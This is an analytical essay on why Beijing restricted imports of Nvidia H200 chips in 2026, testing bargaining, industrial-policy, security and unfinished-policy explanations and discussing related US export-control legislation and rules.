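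Refusing the chips could work as a bargaining tactic only if Washington badly wanted the sales. The White House had reasons to want them, since the government would collect the 25% charge and some officials believed the sales would discourage Chinese competitors. But many China hardliners in Washington opposed the sales and later welcomed the delay, according to a May 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. Beijing's refusal therefore gave the people most opposed to making concessions to China what they wanted.

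The dates of the talks provide a test. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* describes a one-year tariff truce that followed a meeting between Xi and Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China also suspended its export controls on rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need.

| Date | Contact between Trump and Xi | The H200 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meeting in Busan | US presumption of denial in force |
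| 24 November 2025 | Phone call | Washington considering sales |
| January 2026 | Trump planning an April visit | Chinese block, then conditional approvals |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | No deliveries |
| July 2026 | Preparations for Xi's visit to the United States | Chinese plan for possibly fewer than 200,000 chips |
| September 2026 | Second summit of the year | Small deliveries since August |
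| 19 November 2026 | Summit in Shenzhen | Nvidia no longer shipping |

The January approvals came more than two months before the planned visit, and no American concession is publicly known to have preceded them. A negotiator would normally withhold approval until the talks. Beijing kept some leverage, because officials had not settled the conditions and could still prevent the purchases. But if they wanted to keep up the pressure, they had no obvious reason to approve anything in January.

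#### What officials said about chips in May

The trip took place in May instead of April, and Huang joined at the last minute. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". He called H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China (Hunnicutt, 2026).

Trump was less clear when asked on Air Force One whether the H200 had come up. He said "It didn't come up", then a few sentences later that "it did come up" and that "something could happen on that". He also said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. The exchange is in a Senate Democrats transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026).

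Both men could be right if Trump and Xi discussed the H200 outside the formal meeting, or discussed Chinese purchases but not American export controls. Greer's account still weakens the bargaining explanation, because Goujon thought Beijing wanted looser export controls. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* notes that most observers had expected AI and chip policy to be a priority, but neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned the technology disputes.

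Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that easing US chip export controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. It argues that the controls help China become self-reliant by forcing companies to work with Chinese chips, and that officials can tolerate them as long as Washington doesn't suddenly tighten them. If so, Beijing had little to gain by letting in the H200 in exchange for looser controls.

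#### The July plan as a gesture

The best evidence that diplomacy mattered comes from July. Asia Times presented the new plan for H200 purchases as one of several "olive branches" before Xi's expected visit to the United States. The others were larger soybean purchases and the release of a detained Chinese pastor.

Trump had mentioned all three subjects on the flight home in May. He said China would buy billions of dollars' worth of soybeans and that Xi was seriously considering the case of a pastor, presumably the same one. Beijing may therefore have timed the H200 plan to please Trump before the next summit.

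That is different from blocking the chip to extract a concession. The plan may also have had nothing to do with the summit, since The Information's sources said soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities, according to The Straits Times. The gesture was also small, as ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 chips each by mid-August, a month before Xi's visit.

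#### The November summit

By November, Beijing seemed more worried about new US restrictions than about removing existing ones. The United States had just issued its rule on overseas data centres, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

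China also had stronger leverage than blocking chip imports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. American manufacturers would struggle to replace those minerals quickly, while Nvidia had plenty of other customers for its chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the leaders met in Shenzhen.

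Beijing could still use the chips in Hong Kong to bargain with Washington. China and the United States have until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce, and a G20 summit takes place in Miami in December. If Beijing admitted many of the chips around then in return for a US concession, the bargaining explanation would look much stronger.

### The American terms as a reason to refuse

Beijing may have been objecting to the terms of the sale rather than seeking a wider deal. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out the Chinese case. By accepting the revenue share and American testing, Beijing could appear to agree that Washington may profit from China's data centres and set the rules for the country's supply chain. The institute thinks China is unlikely to treat "conditional approval" as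 a substitute for fair market access.

The institute also criticises American officials for blaming the stalled sales on Chinese reluctance while saying little about their own conditions. That criticism is fair for February, when, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the State Department was holding up licences by seeking tighter rules and a national security review. It is less convincing for May, when about ten Chinese companies had US licences and some had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

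The American terms are a poor explanation for the January block. Chinese officials had known about the 25% charge and the routing of the chips through the United States since December. They probably held their meetings with companies before BIS published the remaining conditions. Beijing approved purchases two weeks after publication, although the American rule had not changed.

They may have mattered more in the spring, when unspecified changes on the US side reportedly contributed to Beijing's shift. The 75,000-chip limit for each company may have been one of those changes, because Chinese officials could not have known about it when they gave their January approvals.

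### Claims of hidden access in Nvidia chips

Of the three explanations, only security fears are supported by a formal Chinese complaint, and that complaint was about the H20 rather than the H200. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025).

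Its statement said that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips sold abroad to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Neither claim is evidence that Nvidia had put such functions into the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the statement.

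Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) explains that Representative Bill Foster proposed a bill in May 2025 requiring Nvidia to build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China. The bill suggests that Nvidia's existing chips lacked such tracking, but it also gave Chinese officials reason to worry about later ones.

#### Nvidia's denials

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no "backdoors" that would let anyone control or access them remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Nvidia also denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips contain a switch for disabling them remotely.

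Nvidia argued that any hidden control would endanger all its customers because hackers could find and use it. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system.

Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to avoid hidden controls, since proof of their existence would damage its business everywhere. But Chinese officials could not easily verify its denial. The H200 has about 80 billion transistors, and its behaviour also depends on software that Nvidia updates. An inspection might find a backdoor but could hardly prove there was none. Jin Mei, a Chinese writer quoted by Asia Times, wanted independent verification instead of Nvidia's word.

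On 10 December 2025, two days after Trump approved H200 sales, Nvidia announced that it was developing software to monitor large groups of its chips and send the data to a cloud service. This probably added to China's security fears. The service is optional and customers have to install the software themselves, so Asia Times went too far in concluding that Nvidia would be able to locate all its new chips overseas.

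#### The journey through the United States

Other Chinese commentators worried about tampering during production. One, citing Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360, said someone could insert malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that Chinese users would struggle to detect it (Asia Times). The commentator gave no example of such an attack involving Nvidia.

The US requirement to send H200s through an American testing laboratory gave Chinese security fears a new focus. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) links this route to the collection of the 25% tariff. A Chinese security official could accept that explanation and still dislike Americans handling the chips before delivery.

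The reported Chinese plans were consistent with a fear of hidden access. The exclusions discussed in January and the July limit to public data would keep the H200 away from sensitive users and data. Ma (2025) reported in *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* that Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, had expected use to vary by type of institution because the security concerns were "not baseless".

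Keeping the chips in Hong Kong would also put some distance between them and sensitive systems on the mainland, but would do little about the risk of a remote shutdown, which could stop a company's training run in either place.

Chinese companies appeared to face fewer restrictions on other Nvidia chips than on the H200. These included the RTX Pro 5500 and the chips that Tencent agreed to lease from Oracle. An American company that runs leased machines can shut them down without a hidden switch. Beijing may have considered these risks acceptable for commercial work. If so, fear of hidden access alone cannot explain why it was so strict about the H200.

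### The fear of another cut-off

A chip without backdoors can still be risky to depend on. Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator, distinguished "usage security", meaning freedom from monitoring or control, from "supply security". On supply security, he argued that Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next (Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*).

The Trump administration suddenly stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. That December, a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening export controls could not repair the trust that erratic US policy had damaged, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. A company that writes its programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform would also have to adapt many of them if its supply of chips ended.

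A US ban would prevent a company from adding more H200s and could make repairs and software support harder to get, but it would not remove the chips already installed. Fear of a ban can therefore be a reason to buy quickly, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the US limits. Beijing reportedly did the opposite with the H200, pausing orders to prevent stockpiling.

Fear of a cut-off better explains Beijing's conduct if officials wanted to keep companies from becoming dependent on Nvidia over several years. Sources told Reuters in May that two new supply-chain security regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, had led to closer scrutiny of H200 orders. Daily Sabah reported that one source described a government-wide effort to find and remove foreign dependencies in critical technology.

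These regulations could help explain why the purchases approved in January did not go ahead. The industry and commerce ministries had approved them in principle, but by May the regulations had given officials a new reason to question them. Some companies with US licences also pulled back around that time. It is unclear how much the regulations contributed, because another source gave American changes as part of the reason.

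The case for caution grew stronger in November, when Nvidia halted H200 sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) connects the halt with the new US rule on overseas data centres and Huang's departure, although Nvidia gave no reason. A company that had counted on regular H200 deliveries would have lost them that month, whichever government was responsible.

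### An order to hold the line

The January block may simply have been a way to keep the chips out until officials agreed on what to do with them. Reuters raised the possibility that Beijing was still considering restrictions when it reported the block, and the talk of exemptions for research also suggests that officials had not settled on a policy.

The sequence of events makes this plausible. Companies had placed large orders without waiting for Beijing's decision, and Nvidia was preparing a shipment of 82,000 chips that could arrive by mid-February, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials had little time left to decide on quotas and permitted uses, and it would be much harder to impose conditions once the chips were in companies' data centres.

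An order to customs was a quick solution because officials only had to agree that the chips should wait. This would also explain the severe wording, since customs agents need a clear answer on whether a chip may enter, even if the ministries expect to change that answer within weeks.

#### What the agencies and companies wanted

The agencies' duties gave them reasons to disagree. The NDRC would want a plan for the whole economy, MIIT had to consider both Nvidia's customers and its Chinese rivals, and customs needed an instruction it could apply at the border. The internet regulator had already challenged Nvidia over the H20.

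The companies wanted computing power. A representative of a Chinese cloud provider told the financial magazine Caixin that the H200 was commercially the best option, and a consultant estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million AI chips. But Xiang said there was no shortage and that some computing centres were underused. Officials trying to set a quota in December were hearing very different accounts of how many chips the country needed.

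Opinion did not divide neatly between chip buyers and chipmakers. According to MERICS, Shaojun Wei, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said imported chips could ease the pressure on AI research. His association represents domestic chip companies and might have been expected to oppose imports.

The evidence that policy was unfinished is much stronger than the evidence that the agencies were fighting over it. Several reports, including The Information's in July, describe officials still deciding on quantities and conditions. But no report describes the NDRC, MIIT and customs taking opposing positions, and the NDRC and MIIT ran the December meetings together. Reuters' source in May said pressure was growing in Beijing to block or closely vet the orders, but the report does not identify who was applying it.

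This explanation also becomes less convincing over time. Officials could reasonably take two weeks, or even two months, to design a quota for a controversial product. But by November they had been considering the H200 for 11 months, and the NDRC had a working procedure for approving individual purchases, so keeping the numbers small had probably become the policy.

### Testing the four explanations

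American officials have generally preferred the industrial-policy explanation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in December that China was "rejecting our chips" in favour of its own (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). Lutnick and Trump gave much the same reason in April and May. None of them is neutral, since this explanation makes Beijing responsible for the stalled sales.

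The table shows what each explanation predicts at each stage and how well that fits the reported events. "Industrial policy" means protecting Chinese chipmakers while easing the computing shortage.

| Event | Industrial policy | Bargaining | Security | Unfinished or divided policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January block | Limits on imports, with room for training. **Partly fits**: customs made no known exceptions | A block before talks. **Fits** | A block until officials have assessed the risk. **Fits** | A block until officials have agreed on terms. **Fits** |
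| Approval two weeks later | A limited number for leading AI developers. **Fits** | Approval only after a US concession. **Fails** | A small trial after checks. **Fails**: more than 400,000 chips, with no checks reported | Approval once the terms are ready. **Partly fits**: approval came first |
| Lack of orders | Orders up to the permitted number. **Fails**, unless the conditions made buying too costly | Officials delay final permission until the talks. **Partly fits**: no trade at the May summit | Buyers wait for security clearance. **Partly fits**: scrutiny grew by May | Buyers wait for the terms. **Fits** |
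| Small deliveries from August | Enough chips for leading developers to train models. **Partly fits**: right buyers, very few chips | A release tied to a summit. **Partly fits**: right timing, but a small gesture | Small numbers under strict limits on use. **Fits** | Small batches, decided case by case. **Fits** |
| Hong Kong stockpile | More chips admitted while the shortage lasts. **Fails** | A large release as part of a deal. **Fails so far** | Chips kept away from the mainland. **Fits** | Chips sent before Beijing has decided. **Fits** |

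The lack of orders is the weakest test, because Nvidia had no US licence until February and could not have delivered the chips before then. The stockpile is also hard to interpret. Its size is uncertain and depends both on what Beijing allowed and on how many chips Nvidia or its customers chose to send to Hong Kong.

The bargaining explanation has the most serious flaw. If Beijing had blocked the chip to win a concession, it would not have approved 400,000 chips without getting one, and the export controls should have come up in May. Diplomacy may still have affected the timing of later decisions, especially the July plan.

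Security fears explain the strict limits from July onwards better than they explain the January approval. Such a large approval would be surprising if officials seriously believed that Washington could switch the chips off. The fear of long-term dependence is easier to reconcile with the approval, because officials could have accepted one large purchase as a temporary measure and become less willing to accept more after the new supply-chain rules.

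The table shows no outright failure for the unfinished-policy explanation, partly because almost any action is consistent with officials being undecided. The explanation also does not account for why they wanted to restrict the H200 in the first place, so the motive has to come from one of the other explanations.

Industrial policy and the fear of dependence are compatible explanations. An official with either concern would want companies to use more Chinese chips, and would let in some H200s only while domestic ones are inadequate. Unfinished policy could also explain the abrupt changes in January. The most plausible combination is that officials wanted to limit reliance on Nvidia, stopped imports while they worked out how, and approved a first batch before they had finished.

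Some of these explanations conflict in their stronger forms. If Beijing was carrying out a detailed rationing plan it had settled on before January, the block was not a stopgap by officials who had yet to agree. Beijing also could not have been holding back the H200 mainly to win greater access to American chips if its main aim was to stop relying on them. But it could have been seeking looser controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which would help Chinese companies make their own chips.

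## What Beijing's conduct implies for the American argument over selling chips

Beijing let in a few tens of thousands of H200s and steered them towards training. This complicates the arguments for and against the sales, because Americans on both sides mostly assumed that China would buy as many chips as Washington allowed.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Selling China an older chip such as the H200 fits both principles.

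The argument for selling rests largely on software. A Chinese developer that trains its models on H200s writes for Nvidia's CUDA platform and so has a reason to buy Nvidia again. If it can't get H200s, it may learn to use Huawei's platform and help improve it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Trump approved the sales, presented them as a way to take market share from Huawei with a chip that was behind America's best. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, said officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to exporting enough to "overwhelm" Huawei.

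Supporters also argue that Chinese revenue helps pay for American research. Two million H200s would have brought in about $54 billion, a large sum even for Nvidia. But the company beat its most recent sales forecast without counting the $2.4 billion it earned from China, so its research doesn't seem to depend on sales to China.

The administration responded to security concerns by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*).

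### The case against

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell it chips freely. He thought any Chinese purchase would either deprive an American company of a chip or help a Chinese company or the Chinese military get ahead. But he also defended the new export rule against Democrats there by pointing to its ban on military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*.

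Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that H200s would help China's military with work ranging from nuclear weapons to autonomous drones. He said the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to break down barriers between commercial and military development, makes enforcement harder. The military could also use a model that a civilian company had trained on H200s, as critics of DeepSeek pointed out.

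Policy researchers put more weight on computing power in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. Extra chips would therefore let Chinese developers test more ideas as well as build larger models. Better models would bring in more revenue, which the developers could spend on further research.

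Some Chinese sources agree that the country is short of suitable chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory cites a report in Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, that chips like the H100 and H200 are still preferred for training.

Opponents also doubt that H200 sales would slow Huawei. The Institute for Progress expects China to build up its own chip industry whatever Washington does. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. If manufacturing limits Huawei, losing some customers to Nvidia would make little difference for now.

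### How much computing power the sales could add

In January, a separate analysis from CFR estimated that one million H200s would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. It assumed that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, so that the 50% export limit would allow one million, and that China would take them all. The estimate implies that China's own output in 2026 would equal about 400,000 H200s:

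1,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400,000

Two other think tanks reached similar results. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the export limit at 890,000 chips and the increase at more than 250%, with a larger gain for inference because of the H200's memory. IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could manufacture in 2026, which implies that China's output would be equivalent to only about 250,000 H200s.

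These percentages depend heavily on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H200s in 2026. A million imported H200s would equal 114% of that output, and a smaller percentage of the output of all Chinese chipmakers.

| H200s entering China | Increase, using CFR's implied Chinese output | Increase, using Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei |
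|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (CFR's estimate of the US limit) | 250% | 114% |
| 600,000 (reported stock in Hong Kong) | 150% | 68% |
| 400,000 (Beijing's January approval) | 100% | 45% |
| 30,000 to 50,000 (possible mainland deliveries by November) | 8% to 13% | 3% to 6% |

Even on the higher estimate for Huawei, the January approval would have been a substantial addition. The chips that actually arrived were not.

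IFP also estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster than with 8-bit ones but less precise. The more developers use 4-bit numbers, the larger America's lead. The reduced lead also depends on how many H200s China would buy. The estimate of the reduced lead assumes no export limit, a more permissive policy than the one Washington adopted.

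The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the main question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. Deliveries to the mainland fell well short of even the smaller number.

### What Beijing's refusal implies

Beijing's restrictions are strong evidence against the claim that H200 sales would keep China dependent on American technology. That claim depends on Chinese companies being able to choose their chips, but officials decided who could buy H200s and wanted inference to run on Chinese chips. A company that follows this plan may still train its models with CUDA, but it also has to make them run well on a Chinese platform, so Nvidia's Chinese competitors gain experienced users even when Nvidia makes some sales.

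Sacks replied that China rejected the chips because it wanted to make its own. If so, Beijing may have restricted the H200 because it thought the American strategy could work. That would explain why the strategy failed, but it doesn't show that the strategy could succeed, since Beijing could presumably restrict any other Nvidia chip that threatened Huawei.

A better reply is that many Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia, as the RTX Pro 5500 orders and the high resale prices of H200s suggest. But this dependence had lasted through years of export controls without any large H200 sales, so it is weak evidence that such sales were needed to preserve it.

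Supporters of sales could also argue that Beijing might have accepted more H200s if the American terms had been simpler. Companies placed large orders for the RTX Pro 5500, which isn't subject to the H200's 25% tariff and doesn't have to be sent through an American laboratory. But the RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker chip, and it is not yet clear how Beijing will treat large deliveries of it.

The refusal is also a problem for opponents of sales. If computing power is China's main shortage, Beijing's decision to leave about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is surprising. Opponents can reply that officials accepted slower progress now in return for independence later, and that Chinese companies could rent better Nvidia chips abroad in the meantime. Both replies are plausible, but they also mean that Washington cannot predict from a shortage alone how many chips China will accept.

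### What Beijing's approvals imply

Part of the case for selling, which Trump reportedly accepted, was that Huawei already gave China a good alternative.

Beijing's approvals suggest that Huawei's chips were either not good enough or not available in sufficient numbers. Chinese officials wanted to promote domestic chips and made buyers explain why they needed Nvidia's, but they still agreed to let leading developers buy H200s for training.

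Nvidia can reply that a need for chips to train commercial models is not a military need. Supporters of the sales could also cite the small deliveries as a sign that China can manage without the H200.

Opponents can answer that a small number of chips matters more when they go to the developers best able to use them. Beijing's rationing gives the United States little of what supporters of sales wanted, because Huawei keeps most of its market and Nvidia earns little. The chips Beijing does admit go to training, the use that worries opponents most. The effect on the balance of computing power is small at the reported numbers, but Beijing can take more chips when it wants to, as long as Washington keeps licensing the H200.

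The case for selling also has an internal tension. If Huawei's systems were as good as Nvidia's, Chinese developers would have little reason to stay dependent on Nvidia. Supporters can reply that the dependence comes from Nvidia's software, but then Huawei's hardware is not a full substitute, and selling the H200 gives China something it lacks.

### The AI Overwatch Act

On 21 January, a week after Reuters reported the Chinese block, Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The bill would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one performance threshold and ban sales to China and other countries of concern above a higher one. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

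Mast compared the bill to the rules for foreign arms sales. He said Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for Xbox games, but these chips would shape "the future of military warfare". Sacks endorsed the argument, made in a post on X, that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, wanted Congress to review applications at the start of the process so that the review wouldn't delay production.

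The committee was less opposed to the H200 than its 42 to 2 vote suggests. The bill did not ban the chip, although the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, wished it did. The committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment stating that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Republicans may have been more critical in private, as one of Axios' sources had heard no support among House members for the administration's chip export policy.

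In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A similar attempt had failed the year before, when Congress dropped a measure, opposed by Nvidia, that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding several chip bills to the defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The package had not become law by 5 December.

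The version Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In January, Meeks had expected the ban to last at least two years. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. The president could veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The review would therefore be more likely to expose and delay H200 sales than to prevent them.

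The package also includes the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. These restrictions are another way to slow Huawei, and unlike H200 sales, they don't require Beijing's cooperation or give Chinese developers more computing power.

### The Chip Security Act and tracking

Mast's committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March. The bill would require the Commerce Department to set security mechanisms so that exported chips reach their intended destinations, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Faisal reports that this would mean tracking the chips' location or monitoring inventories. The bill is part of the same defence package.

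Better tracking would address one of the opponents' main concerns. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had just announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits.

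But tracking that makes Washington more comfortable with selling H200s could also make legal sales harder by making Beijing less willing to admit the chips. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking functions when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025. If Congress passes the bill, Chinese officials will be able to point to a law instead of a proposal.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

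Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that Nvidia was not allowed to sell it in China. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule, which BIS filed on 16 November and put into force on 19 November, narrows that exception. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other listed countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, either at one site or across several linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H200s, that is:

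12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

It would take 758 chips about five months to repeat V3's final training run at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a modest service or experiment with smaller models, but not to train a leading model quickly. The 100,000 chips that Tencent agreed to lease in Southeast Asia would be hundreds of times the threshold if they were all B300s.

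The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It says in the rule that the restrictions are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

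BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release (2026). Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026).

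The rule probably matters more to Chinese developers than the H200 decision did. The Institute for Progress forecast how much computing power they would be renting abroad by the end of 2026, and that amount is at least 20 times what several major companies may have received in H200s on the mainland. Supporters of sales can argue that cutting off these rentals will push developers towards Huawei, though opponents can answer that Huawei has no spare chips to sell them.

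The rule's effect depends largely on enforcement. It applies when an exporter has "knowledge" of how a data centre will use the chips, and Chinese customers may try to conceal their role by using other companies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements are contestable.
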